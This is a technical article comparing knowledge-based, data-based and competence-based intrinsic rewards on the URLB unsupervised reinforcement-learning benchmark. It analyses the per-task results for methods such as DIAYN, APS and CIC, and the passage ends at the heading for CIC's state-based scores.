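# How skill-learning objectives compare with curiosity and state coverage on unsupervised reinforcement-learning benchmarks

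## The three families of intrinsic reward and how they are tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward over time, and most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

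Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent on a reward that a person writes for one task, such as walking forward, and the agent learns to do little else. Unsupervised reinforcement learning first trains the agent without a task, using an intrinsic reward that the agent computes from its own experience. The aim is for the agent to learn ways of balancing, moving or reaching that help it learn later tasks faster.

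Benchmarks group intrinsic rewards into three families. Knowledge-based objectives reward the agent for reaching states where a learned model predicts badly or is uncertain. Data-based objectives reward the agent for visiting a wide spread of states. Competence-based objectives, also known as intrinsic control, reward the agent for learning skills that an observer could tell apart by the states they reach. A skill is a policy's behaviour when an extra input, the skill vector, is held at one value.

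### Pretraining without a task, then fine-tuning on one

The three families measure different things on different scales, so it would be pointless to compare how much intrinsic reward each agent earns. Researchers compare how quickly the pretrained agents learn real tasks. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, describe the general setting: a long period of training without any reward from the environment, then a short one with it. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, the paper that introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, turned this into a fixed procedure:

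1. Start from randomly initialised networks: an actor (the policy), a critic that estimates future return, and an encoder that compresses observations.
2. Let the agent act, with some random noise on its actions, and store every transition in a memory, the replay buffer. Update the networks on samples from the buffer, using the intrinsic reward.
3. After a set number of steps, save the weights.
4. For each task, load the saved weights, empty the buffer, train on the task reward for far fewer steps, and measure the return.

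Emptying the buffer means that pretraining can help only through the network weights, so an agent gets no direct credit for collecting varied data. Laskin and colleagues considered scoring data diversity instead, but found it hard to define a general measure. They also considered testing whether agents could reach given goals without further training, but this would have restricted the benchmark to agents that accept goals as input. They chose fine-tuning because it works for every family.

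In the second phase, a skill-learning agent must also choose a skill, because its policy needs a value for the skill vector before it can act. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced the skill-learning method DIAYN in *Diversity is All You Need*. They picked the skill that already earned the most task reward and fine-tuned from there. In URLB, the competence-based agents spend the first 4,000 steps of fine-tuning choosing a skill, according to *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Those steps come out of the same small budget that the other agents have for learning the task.

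### Where the typology comes from

The vocabulary is older than the benchmarks and comes from developmental robotics, which borrowed it from psychology. *What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) set out a formal typology of computational approaches. The later survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes this typology as separating knowledge-based from competence-based models.

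*How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, a follow-up paper by Oudeyer and Kaplan, explains the difference between knowledge-based and competence-based models. In a knowledge-based model, the robot compares what it expected with what happened. In a competence-based model, the robot sets itself a goal, tries to reach it for a while, and measures how far short it fell. The reward depends on that shortfall or on how fast it shrinks over repeated attempts. The paper also adds a morphological class, which rewards relations among sensor channels at a single moment. The benchmarks leave this class out.

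The three-way division is more recent. Srinivas and Abbeel (2021) introduced it in *Unsupervised Learning for RL*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Both benchmark papers credit them in footnotes, as do Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) in their survey, *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The labels have changed meaning since Oudeyer and Kaplan used them. They classed a reward for improbable events, $C\,(1 - P(e))$, as knowledge-based, but a benchmark author would probably call it data-based because it rewards visiting rarely seen states. The meaning of "competence" has changed more. The skill-learning methods in the benchmarks maximise the mutual information between skill and state, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They have no goal state, and so no distance from one. Oudeyer and Kaplan class a close relative, empowerment,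 as knowledge-based. It rewards an agent for having actions that carry a lot of information into its later perceptions. Eysenbach and colleagues, however, describe DIAYN as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills.

Under the older typology, DIAYN would arguably count as knowledge-based, though one could defend the newer label by treating "be recognisable as skill 7" as a kind of self-set goal. Either way, benchmark results for "competence-based" methods are about skill learning through mutual information, and we can learn little from them about robots that practise goals of their own choosing.

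### Eight methods and their rewards

URLB includes eight methods, all with the same underlying learning algorithm, so only the intrinsic reward differs. The table gives each reward up to scaling, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ (or a learned encoding of it), $a_t$ is the action and $z$ is the skill. Laskin and colleagues instead write $\mathbf{z}$ for the encoded state and $\mathbf{w}$ for the skill, which is easy to confuse with the notation in the rest of the literature.

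| Method | Family | Intrinsic reward | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM (Intrinsic Curiosity Module) | Knowledge | $\lVert g(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1}\rVert^2$ | Transitions that a learned model $g$ predicts badly |
| Disagreement | Knowledge | $\mathrm{Var}_i\,\{g_i(s_t,a_t)\}$ | Transitions on which several learned models give different predictions |
| RND (Random Network Distillation) | Knowledge | $\lVert g(s_t,a_t) - \tilde g(s_t,a_t)\rVert^2$ | Inputs on which $g$ has not yet learned to copy a frozen random network $\tilde g$ |
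| APT (Active Pre-Training) | Data | $\sum_{j \in \text{random}} \log \lVert s_t - s_j\rVert$ | States far from their nearest neighbours in a random sample of past states |
| ProtoRL | Data | $\sum_{j \in \text{prototypes}} \log \lVert s_t - s_j\rVert$ | States far from the nearest cluster centres of past states |
| SMM (State Marginal Matching) | Competence | $\log p^*(s) - \log q_z(s) - \log p(z) + \log d(z \mid s)$ | States that a target distribution favours, that the current skill rarely visits, and that give the skill away |
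| DIAYN (Diversity is All You Need) | Competence | $\log q(z \mid s) + \text{const.}$ | States from which a discriminator can infer the skill |
| APS (Active Pretraining with Successor Features) | Competence | $r^{\text{APT}}(s) + \log q(s \mid z)$ | States far from past ones that are also typical of the current skill |

ICM is based on the intuition that an agent predicts badly in places it has rarely visited. But some things stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. In the standard example, known as the "noisy TV problem", an agent with ICM's reward could watch a television showing static forever. Xie and colleagues describe the problem by distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and does not shrink.

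Disagreement is designed to isolate the epistemic part. It trains an ensemble of models (five in URLB) and uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. The models all make large errors on static, but with enough data their predictions become roughly the same, so the variance and the reward fall toward zero.

RND trains a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network rather than to predict the environment, so a familiar input stops giving reward once the learned network has fitted it. Laskin and colleagues still list RND as vulnerable to noisy televisions, which makes sense if the static keeps producing inputs that the learned network has never seen. Their formula gives both networks the action as well as the observation, as in the table above, but the architecture they list takes only the observation.

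The data-based rewards come from a particle estimate of entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(s)$ and measures how spread out a distribution is. Computing entropy directly would require the density $p(s)$, which is very hard to model for images or other high-dimensional states, so Liu and Abbeel estimate it from distances between states. They treat $n$ visited states as points in a $d$-dimensional space and draw a ball around each point $i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The ball holds about $k$ of the $n$ points, so the density there is roughly $k/(n v_i)$, where $v_i$ is the ball's volume. Substituting this for $p(s)$ gives an entropy estimate that grows with the average of $\log v_i$. Because the volume grows as the radius to the power $d$, the estimate is, up to constants, a sum of log distances. The agent can use each state's term in this sum as its reward for that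 state.

In practice Liu and Abbeel average over all $k$ neighbours, which they found more stable, and add 1 inside the logarithm:

$$r(s) = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert s - s^{(j)}\rVert^{d}\Big).$$

Searching the whole replay buffer for neighbours takes a lot of computation, so APT searches a random batch, and ProtoRL searches a set of prototypes, which are the centres of clusters fitted to the buffer. Both methods depend on the encoding, because the distance between two states is meaningful only if the encoding places similar situations close together.

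SMM could be placed in either of two families, because two of its terms are about coverage and the other two are DIAYN's reward. Laskin and colleagues classify it as competence-based, though they note that the original method also has a version without skills. Xie and colleagues list it under data coverage. URLB has only three competence-based methods, so moving SMM to another family would change what the competence average means.

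### From mutual information to a reward for each step

Both DIAYN and APS start from the mutual information between state and skill. It has two equivalent forms:

$$I(s;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid s) = H(s) - H(s \mid z).$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about which skill is running before anyone looks at the state, and $H(z \mid s)$ is the uncertainty left after looking. Their difference is large when skills are varied and the state reveals which one is active. Call this the skill-entropy form. The other, the state-entropy form, is large when the agent as a whole visits many states but each single skill visits few. DIAYN uses the skill-entropy form and APS the state-entropy form. (URLB's main text has these the wrong way round, and its appendix has them right.)

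For DIAYN, Eysenbach and colleagues make $H(z)$ as large as possible simply by drawing skills from a fixed uniform distribution $p(z)$. The agent can then only affect the remaining term,

$$-H(z \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s)\big],$$

where the average runs over skills and the states they visit. Here $p(z \mid s)$ is the true probability that skill $z$ was running, given that the agent is in state $s$. By Bayes' rule,

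$$p(z \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(s \mid z')\,p(z')},$$

so computing it would mean knowing how often every skill visits $s$. In a continuous state space nobody can add that up exactly, and the answer changes with every update to the policy.

The way out is to train a discriminator $q(z \mid s)$, a network that receives a state and outputs a probability for each skill. For any such network,

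$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the discriminator's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

$$I(s;z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big].$$

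This is the variational lower bound, which Laskin and colleagues, in *CIC*, trace to Barber and Agakov (2003). A better discriminator brings the bound closer to the true mutual information, and a policy whose skills visit more recognisable states pushes the bound up. Since the right-hand side averages a quantity that exists for each single state, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it by using that quantity as the reward:

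$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

Training alternates between the two networks. The agent samples a skill, acts according to it, and receives this reward at every step, while the discriminator learns to predict the skill from the same states. The setup is cooperative because both networks benefit when the discriminator predicts correctly, whereas in adversarial schemes one network improves at the other's expense.

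With 16 equally likely skills, $p(z) = 1/16$, so $-\log p(z) = \log 16$, or about 2.77 in natural logarithms. The agent receives this full reward when the discriminator identifies the skill with certainty ($q = 1$), because $\log q$ is then 0. The reward falls to about 2.08 when $q = 1/2$, and to 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance ($q = 1/16$). If the discriminator is confidently wrong and gives the true skill a probability of 0.001, the reward is about $-4.14$.

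The reward cannot rise above $\log 16$, and an agent reaches that maximum as soon as its skills are perfectly distinguishable, whether they differ by an entire gait or by the angle of a knee. To address this problem, Eysenbach and colleagues included another term in their full objective, $H(a \mid s,z)$, which rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while staying recognisable. This is meant to push skills far apart, because noisy skills that stay close together are easily confused. They optimised the objective with soft actor-critic, an algorithm with a built-in bonus for random actions.

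Judging from its description, URLB's version of DIAYN lacks this term and so tests only the mutual-information part of the method. For state-based inputs, URLB trains every method with DDPG, whose policy is deterministic apart from added exploration noise, and changes only the intrinsic reward. Eysenbach and colleagues note that for deterministic policies their objective reduces to $I(s;z)$.

APS takes a similar approach, starting from the state-entropy form. It estimates $H(s)$ with APT's particle reward and replaces the unknown $p(s \mid z)$ with a learned $q(s \mid z)$ built on successor features, which are predictions of the features a policy will encounter. Its reward in the table is the sum of these two terms.

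The two forms of mutual information are equal only when every term is exact, and approximating the terms makes each form favour different behaviour. DIAYN samples skills uniformly, which fixes $H(z)$ at its maximum, and no term directly rewards reaching new states. Laskin and colleagues argue in *CIC* that a maximal $H(z)$ therefore does not guarantee varied behaviour when there are few skills compared with states. Liu and Abbeel add that earlier methods based on the state-entropy form also had trouble exploring, because their learned density model rewarded familiar states more than new ones. APS's particle term explicitly rewards spreading out across states, which partly addresses both problems.

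### Normalised score and interquartile mean

Returns on different tasks are not comparable, so benchmark authors divide by a reference:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{return of the fine-tuned agent}}{\text{return of the reference agent}}.$$

In URLB, the reference agent uses the same learning algorithm without pretraining and trains on the task reward for 2 million steps. If the reference agent reaches a return of 800 and a pretrained agent reaches 400 after its short fine-tuning, the pretrained agent's score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the pretrained agent performs about as well as the reference agent after a small fraction of the task-rewarded steps, and Laskin and colleagues would then consider the benchmark solved.

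URLB includes a baseline agent that starts from random weights and gets the same fine-tuning budget as the pretrained agents. Comparing their scores with the baseline's isolates the effect of pretraining, because an agent without pretraining also learns something in the short fine-tuning phase and may learn a lot on an easy task.

Results in reinforcement learning vary with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so researchers repeat each experiment over several seeds. *URLB* reports means with standard errors. *CIC* mainly uses the interquartile mean (IQM), as Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommend. The IQM is the average score after discarding the lowest-scoring quarter of runs and the highest-scoring quarter. If eight runs score 0.02, 0.05, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.65, the two failed runs lower the mean to 0.43, while the IQM, which uses only the middle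 four, is 0.53.

The IQM is less sensitive than the mean to a few outlier runs, which makes comparisons steadier, but it also hides how bad the failures were. Pooling across tasks makes this worse. Twelve tasks with ten seeds each give 120 runs, and the IQM ignores the scores of the bottom 30. A method could fail completely on three of the twelve tasks and have the same IQM as if it had done somewhat poorly on them. The mean would be lower for complete failure, so it is risky to compare a mean from one paper with an IQM from another.

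## The 2021 benchmark: skill-learning methods came last on average

Before URLB, comparing curiosity with skill learning meant comparing papers that used different tasks, test procedures and learning algorithms. ICM had used the PPO algorithm and APT had used soft actor-critic (SAC), so a gap between their scores could have come from the algorithm rather than the intrinsic reward. Laskin and colleagues put eight methods into one codebase and changed only the reward. The skill-learning (competence-based) methods did worse on average than the curiosity and state-coverage methods.

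Skill-learning methods seem to have come last on average across all twelve tasks. But the per-task results in the paper's appendix are much more mixed, and they contradict some of the findings in its main text.

### Three bodies, twelve tasks and one learning algorithm

URLB takes its environments from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used collection of physics simulations. It has three bodies with four tasks each, which Laskin and colleagues list from easiest to hardest:

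- **Walker** is a two-legged body that can move only within a vertical plane. Its tasks are to stand, walk, run and flip.
- **Quadruped** is a four-legged body in three dimensions. Its tasks are to stand, walk, run and jump.
- **Jaco** is a robot arm with six degrees of freedom and a three-fingered gripper. Its tasks are to reach a target at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right.

The agent pretrains on one body and then fine-tunes separately on each of that body's four tasks. Each body comes in two versions. In the state version, the agent receives coordinates that describe the body in a form almost ideal for control. In the pixel version, it receives camera images and must also learn to extract the useful information from them. Laskin and colleagues ran both versions to separate two things pretraining might teach: how to behave, and how to represent what the agent sees.

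All eight methods learn with DDPG from states and with DrQ-v2, which adapts DDPG to images, from pixels. Laskin and colleagues preferred DDPG to SAC because SAC's policy tends to lose its randomness, and because DDPG had recently proved more robust on Control Suite tasks. DDPG trains its critic $Q$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(o_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma\,\bar{Q}(o_{t+1}, \pi(o_{t+1}))\big)^2\Big],$$

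where $o_t$ is the observation, $\pi$ is the policy and $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. In words, the critic's estimate for this step should equal the reward now plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The policy then shifts toward the actions that the critic rates highest. During pretraining $r_t$ is the intrinsic reward, so a saved critic holds predictions of intrinsic reward and not of anything a task pays for.

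Pretraining lasts up to 2 million steps, with checkpoints at 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million. From each checkpoint, the agent fine-tunes for 100,000 steps per task, a twentieth of the reference agent's training. With ten seeds, there are 2 input types × 12 tasks × 8 methods × 10 seeds × 4 checkpoints, or 7,680 runs, which Laskin and colleagues round to 8,000. Each run took between half an hour and 12 hours, and they used 100 V100 GPUs (data-centre graphics processors).

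The fine-tuning procedure differs slightly between methods. According to the code documentation, rll-research's *The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB)*, fine-tuning normally loads the saved actor and critic into a plain DDPG agent. Skill-learning methods instead keep their own agent, presumably because something has to supply the skill vector. The code also contains two versions of APT that learn an encoding differently, while the paper has a single column of APT results.

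### How much pretraining helped at all

No method solved the benchmark. The best ones reached 40–70% of the reference agent's return after fine-tuning. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar et al., 2023) later reported 93.59% with an agent that learns a model of its environment.

Laskin and colleagues report that, when agents learned from states, a baseline that started from random weights was competitive with most of the pretrained agents. In their tables, eight methods can be compared with this baseline on twelve tasks. After 2 million steps of pretraining from states, the pretrained agent had the higher mean in 56 of the 96 comparisons and the baseline in 40. On Walker's flip task, the baseline's mean of 538 was higher than that of all eight pretrained agents. Many of these gaps are small compared with the standard errors, so the exact count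 doesn't mean much, but the results give little reason to conclude that pretraining reliably helped.

Laskin and colleagues report that the baseline did worse from pixels than from states, and they take this as a sign that pretraining is valuable for learning representations. The results for the knowledge-based methods fit that explanation well. After 2 million steps, these methods beat the baseline in 32 of 36 comparisons from pixels, against 26 of 36 from states. The results for the other five methods don't fit it, because they beat the baseline in only 14 of 60 comparisons from pixels, against 30 of 60 from states. APT and SMM did not beat it on any pixel task. If pretraining on images teaches a useful representation, the benefit depends heavily on the intrinsic reward used.

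Laskin and colleagues also found that most methods lost 20–50% of their score when they moved from states to pixels, especially on Quadruped and Jaco. ICM was one exception, with a mean return over the four Quadruped tasks of 203 from states and 325 from pixels. The two versions also differ in more than their input. An agent working from pixels holds each action for two frames of the simulation, while an agent working from states chooses a new action every frame. The paper's hyperparameter table counts training in frames, so the pixel agents made half as many decisions in the same number of frames. They also learned from smaller batches, of 256 transitions instead of 1,024. The gap between states and pixels therefore probably overstates how much learning from images lowers scores, though we can't tell by how much from these runs.

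### Longer pretraining helped on Quadruped and hurt on the arm

Laskin and colleagues plotted the fine-tuned score against the length of pretraining for each of 18 combinations of method family, body and input type. In 9 of them, the score stayed flat or fell as pretraining got longer, although one would expect more practice to help an agent adapt faster. They call this potentially the biggest drawback of current methods, because reward-free experience is supposed to be unlimited.

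The direction of the effect depends mostly on the body. The table below gives the mean return over each body's four tasks, from states, after 100,000 and after 2 million steps of pretraining. Each value is an average of the paper's per-task means, not normalised because the paper does not include the reference returns. Returns on Jaco are much lower than on the other two bodies, so the values are comparable only within a body.

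| Method | Family | Walker, 100k → 2M | Quadruped, 100k → 2M | Jaco, 100k → 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 628 | 254 | 100 |
| ICM | Knowledge | 667 → 632 | 265 → 203 | 146 → 120 |
| Disagreement | Knowledge | 711 → 656 | 286 → 673 | 145 → 128 |
| RND | Knowledge | 706 → 676 | 315 → 671 | 148 → 113 |
| APT | Data | 704 → 624 | 307 → 464 | 144 → 113 |
| ProtoRL | Data | 633 → 582 | 231 → 426 | 99 → 123 |
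| SMM | Competence | 491 → 658 | 317 → 267 | 53 → 44 |
| DIAYN | Competence | 495 → 536 | 247 → 526 | 48 → 20 |
| APS | Competence | 667 → 566 | 584 → 580 | 165 → 84 |

On Quadruped, five of the eight methods improved a lot with longer pretraining, and RND and Disagreement more than doubled their returns. On Jaco, every method except ProtoRL got worse. Most got worse on Walker too, although SMM's returns rose by a third.

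DIAYN is the clearest example of an objective that helped one robot and hurt another. On Quadruped, its mean score rose at every checkpoint, from 247 to 321, 441 and 526. After 2 million pretraining steps, it scored 578 on jump, 415 on run, 706 on stand and 406 on walk. These scores were far above the baseline on all four tasks, and above both data-based methods on every task except walk, where APT scored 434. On the Jaco arm, DIAYN's mean fell at every checkpoint, from 48 to 43, 30 and 20, while an agent without pretraining reached 100. DIAYN's pretrained weights were a much worse starting point than random ones for 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on the arm.

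Laskin and colleagues don't explain why longer pretraining can make an agent perform worse, but they suggest that better fine-tuning might solve part of the problem. When fine-tuning begins, the critic still predicts the pretraining reward, and the actor still behaves in ways that earned it. Longer pretraining plausibly makes both harder to undo. This can't be the full explanation, because Disagreement and RND load their networks in the same way and improved greatly on Quadruped. Perhaps all four Quadruped tasks needed behaviors that these methods had learned in pretraining, such as staying upright and moving around.

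### APS had an early lead that the paper's summary leaves out

After 100,000 steps of pretraining from states, the competence-based method APS had the highest mean on eight of the twelve URLB tasks: Walker flip, all four Quadruped tasks, and three of the four Jaco tasks. Laskin and colleagues' own results therefore do not support their statement that no competence-based method had the best mean performance on any task.

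Some of these leads mean very little. On Jaco's top-left target APS scored 153 and ICM 152, with standard errors of 13 and 24. One way to sort real leads from noise is to compare the gap with the combined standard error, which is the square root of the two squared errors added together. By this measure, only three of the eight leads exceed two combined standard errors, and all three are on Quadruped:

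- On walk, APS scored 664 ± 56, and the next best method, Disagreement, scored 265 ± 45.
- On run, APS scored 420 ± 49 and SMM scored 224 ± 33.
- On jump, APS scored 589 ± 57 and SMM scored 386 ± 56.

These effects are large, and the gap on walk is more than five combined standard errors. SMM, which Laskin and colleagues also class as competence-based, was second on both run and jump.

The lead then disappeared quickly. APS had the highest mean on two tasks after 500,000 steps (Quadruped stand and walk), none after 1 million, and one after 2 million. That was Quadruped run, where APS scored 465 and RND 462, with standard errors of 37 and 23. The paper's statement is therefore literally false even at 2 million steps, but the one exception is effectively a tie. The statement probably refers to the 2-million-step results, which are the paper's headline results.

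APS lost its lead on Quadruped because the other methods caught up, and on Jaco because its own scores fell. On Quadruped, APS scored 584 at the first checkpoint, after 100,000 steps of pretraining, and had barely changed by the last. RND averaged 315 after 100,000 steps, 535 after 500,000 and 617 after 1 million, so it needed between five and ten times as much pretraining to reach APS's initial score. On Jaco, APS dropped from 165 to 124, 101 and 84 over the four checkpoints, which took it from the best method on the arm to below the baseline.

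After 100,000 steps of pretraining, a skill-learning method was the best of URLB's eight methods from states, though the other two skill-learning methods did poorly on Walker and Jaco. A researcher interested in short pretraining would therefore draw a quite different conclusion from the same experiment.

The paper's account of the leading methods also conflicts with the tables. Laskin and colleagues name APT and ProtoRL as the leading methods from states after 2 million steps, and ICM as the leading method from pixels. But APT had the highest mean on no state task, and ProtoRL had it on only one, Jaco's top-left target. Disagreement or RND led or tied for the lead on ten of the twelve, and Disagreement beat APT on every state task except Walker stand, where it scored 907 to APT's 914. ICM led on none of the pixel tasks, where Disagreement led on all the Walker and Jaco tasks and RND on all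 the Quadruped tasks. ICM did beat the baseline on all twelve pixel tasks, but so did RND.

Laskin and colleagues kept both statements in the published NeurIPS version, so these are not slips from an early draft. They may have written the text from an earlier set of results, or the plots may use different data from the tables. Either way, the tables seem like the better guide to what happened, because they give specific numbers with standard errors.

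### From pixels, DIAYN beat APT on every task

The ranking of the families changes again when agents learn from images. After 2 million steps from pixels, DIAYN had a higher mean than APT on all twelve tasks. On Quadruped stand, for example, DIAYN scored 426 and APT 243. DIAYN also scored higher than ProtoRL, the other data-based method, on all four Quadruped tasks, but lower on the other eight.

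Much of this is due to APT's low scores. It scored 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four Jaco tasks, and 35 on Walker walk, where the baseline scored 141. APS and SMM did about as badly on those two bodies. APT and APS share the particle reward, which depends on distances between encoded states, so a poor encoding of the images could explain why both failed. But ProtoRL also relies on distances, and it did much better on Walker, scoring 297 on the walk task. The difference might be that ProtoRL trains its encoding with a clustering method designed for images, though Laskin and colleagues did not test this.

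DIAYN's reward needs only a discriminator that can recognise the skill, and no measure of distance, so a poor encoding may harm it less. Even so, when learning from pixels it beat the baseline on only six of the twelve tasks, and on Jaco it scored between 7 and 16, while the baseline scored between 23 and 40.

SMM's pixel results after 1 million and 2 million steps are identical on all twelve tasks, including the standard errors. Separate fine-tuning runs from two different checkpoints would not produce this, so somebody probably copied a column or evaluated the same checkpoint twice. This makes little difference to the comparison, since SMM was below the baseline on every pixel task at both points, but its pixel results can't be used to judge the effect of training for longer than 1 million steps.

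### The family averages depend on which methods are in them

In their main plots, Laskin and colleagues average the scores of all the methods in a family. There are only two data-based methods and three in each of the other families, so one bad method can lower its family's score considerably. On Quadruped from states, the knowledge-based family averaged 515, which isn't close to any of its three methods' means. ICM had the lowest mean of all eight methods, at 203, while the other two knowledge-based methods had the highest, at 671 and 673.

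The averages also depend on how SMM is classified, since it could count as either competence-based or data-based. The next table gives the family averages after 2 million steps, again as raw returns, then recalculates two of them with SMM counted as data-based.

| Group | Walker, states | Quadruped, states | Jaco, states | Walker, pixels | Quadruped, pixels | Jaco, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
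| Baseline | 628 | 254 | 100 | 119 | 224 | 31 |
| Knowledge-based | 655 | 515 | 121 | 300 | 301 | 79 |
| Data-based | 603 | 445 | 118 | 165 | 177 | 19 |
| Competence-based | 587 | 458 | 49 | 91 | 221 | 5 |
| Data-based, with SMM | 621 | 386 | 93 | 128 | 181 | 13 |
| Competence-based, without SMM | 551 | 553 | 52 | 108 | 237 | 7 |

Even with the original grouping, the competence-based methods beat the data-based ones on Quadruped, slightly from states and clearly from pixels, where they had the higher average on all four tasks. On Walker from states, they were behind the data-based methods by only 16 points out of about 600. Most of their deficit from states comes from the Jaco arm, where they reached less than half the return of either other family. Each body contributes four of the twelve normalised scores, so Jaco counts for a third of the average.

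Moving SMM out of the competence-based family leaves DIAYN and APS, and raises the family from second place to first on Quadruped from states, with 553 against 515 for the knowledge-based methods. It lowers the family's average on Walker, where SMM did well, and the family still does poorly on Jaco.

Skill-learning methods did lag on average, but results varied widely by method and body. The most consistent pattern in the tables is that RND did well nearly everywhere, while the skill-learning methods did well on Quadruped and very badly at controlling an arm. The benchmark had only one arm, so it can't settle whether that arm is a special case or whether these methods do poorly at manipulation in general.

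### Tuning, skill length and a missing part of APS

Laskin and colleagues fixed the shared learning algorithm's settings at values from earlier work. They chose the settings specific to each method with a grid sweep, trying many combinations and keeping the ones that performed best. They don't say which score they used to compare combinations, but it was presumably the return on the downstream tasks, the paper's only measure of performance.

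If so, the scores are somewhat optimistic, because Laskin and colleagues describe no separate set of tasks for choosing the settings. It would also mean that the sweep used task rewards to shape pretraining, which is supposed to have none. A researcher with no task in mind during pretraining could not have run such a sweep. A method that works only with carefully chosen settings would therefore look better in URLB than it would in practice.

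It is unclear whether this hurt the competence-based methods in particular. The sweep should have found good settings for them too, as long as the grid included some. But the paper does not describe the grid, and it lists one final setting per method for all three bodies, even though a number of skills that suits a four-legged body may well be wrong for an arm. These settings matter a lot for skill learning. DIAYN had 16 skills, SMM a four-dimensional skill vector and APS a ten-dimensional one, and Laskin and colleagues suspect that such small skill spaces are why the competence-based methods did badly.

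Skill length is another such setting. DIAYN draws a new skill every 50 steps in URLB, whereas a skill lasts for a whole episode in the original method. Right after a switch, the body is still where the previous skill left it, so the discriminator receives states from the old skill labelled as the new one. A behaviour that takes a while to become recognisable earns little reward before the next switch, which would favour skills that the body can adopt quickly. The paper doesn't compare skill lengths, so it's unclear whether this mattered much.

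APS ran without one of its original components, generalised policy improvement. With successor features, an agent can estimate how well each of its skills would do on a new task without trying them all out. If $\psi_z(s,a)$ is the prediction of the features that skill $z$ will encounter after action $a$, and $w$ is the set of weights that turns features into task reward, then the agent acts by choosing

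$$\arg\max_a \,\max_z \; \psi_z(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

It can therefore follow one skill in one state and a different skill in the next, and if the predictions are exact, the result is at least as good as the best single skill. Laskin and colleagues mention in a footnote that APS uses this step on Atari games but that they did not implement it for continuous control, and they don't give a reason. One difficulty is that an Atari agent has only a handful of joystick actions to compare, whereas a simulated body has a continuous range of actions.

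Without this step, APS has to start from one skill and fine-tune it as usual. It is hard to guess how much this lowered its scores. Its poor results on Jaco after long pretraining might come from the skills themselves, in which case a better way of combining them would not help. But URLB's DIAYN also appears to lack the term that rewards random actions, which would make two of the three competence-based entries simplified versions of the original methods.

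## Later methods on the same twelve tasks

Small skill spaces were one suspected reason for the poor 2021 results. Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), which several of URLB's authors published in 2022, uses skill vectors with 64 continuous dimensions, compared with ten for APS. Laskin and colleagues argue that mutual information is a sound objective and that earlier methods estimated it badly. CIC beat all eight of URLB's methods on average, but its reward is very close to APT's state-coverage reward, and researchers disagree about whether its success is evidence for skill learning.

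### How CIC works

CIC starts from the state-entropy form of mutual information, but uses transitions instead of single states:

$$I(\tau;z) = H(\tau) - H(\tau \mid z), \qquad \tau = (s, s').$$

A transition $\tau$ is a pair of consecutive states. Pretraining repeats these steps:

1. Every 50 time steps, draw a new skill $z$, which is a list of 64 numbers between 0 and 1. The policy receives it along with the state.
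2. Store each transition together with the skill that produced it.
3. Sample a batch of $N = 1{,}024$ transitions. One network turns each transition into an embedding (a short vector), and another does the same for each skill.
4. Train both networks to match each skill to its own transition.
5. Reward the policy for transitions whose embeddings lie far from their nearest neighbours, and update the policy with DDPG.

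Step 4 uses a contrastive loss, which works like a multiple-choice test. For skill $i$, the networks must pick the right transition out of all $N$ in the batch:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(c_{ij})}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\cos\big(g_z(z_i),\, g_\tau(\tau_j)\big)}{T}.$$

Here $g_z$ and $g_\tau$ are the two networks, the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Guessing at random gives a loss of $\log 1024$, or about 6.93. The contrastive test needs only a batch of examples, so it can handle a continuous range of skills, which a discriminator with one output per skill, like DIAYN's, can't.

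The drawback is that a contrastive estimate of mutual information cannot exceed $\log N$, even when the true value is higher. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that the estimate needs to be tight, because equally loose estimates work well for learning image representations.

The reward in step 5, $r_{\text{CIC}}$, is APT's particle reward computed on the new embedding.

Fine-tuning begins with the usual 4,000 steps for choosing a skill. That is only four episodes on Walker or Quadruped, far too few to search 64 dimensions. Laskin and colleagues therefore set all 64 numbers in the skill to the same value, try values from 0 to 1, and keep the best. This searches only one diagonal of the skill space, so it may miss much better skills. The agent then trains on the task for the remaining 96,000 steps with its skill fixed.

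### CIC's scores from states

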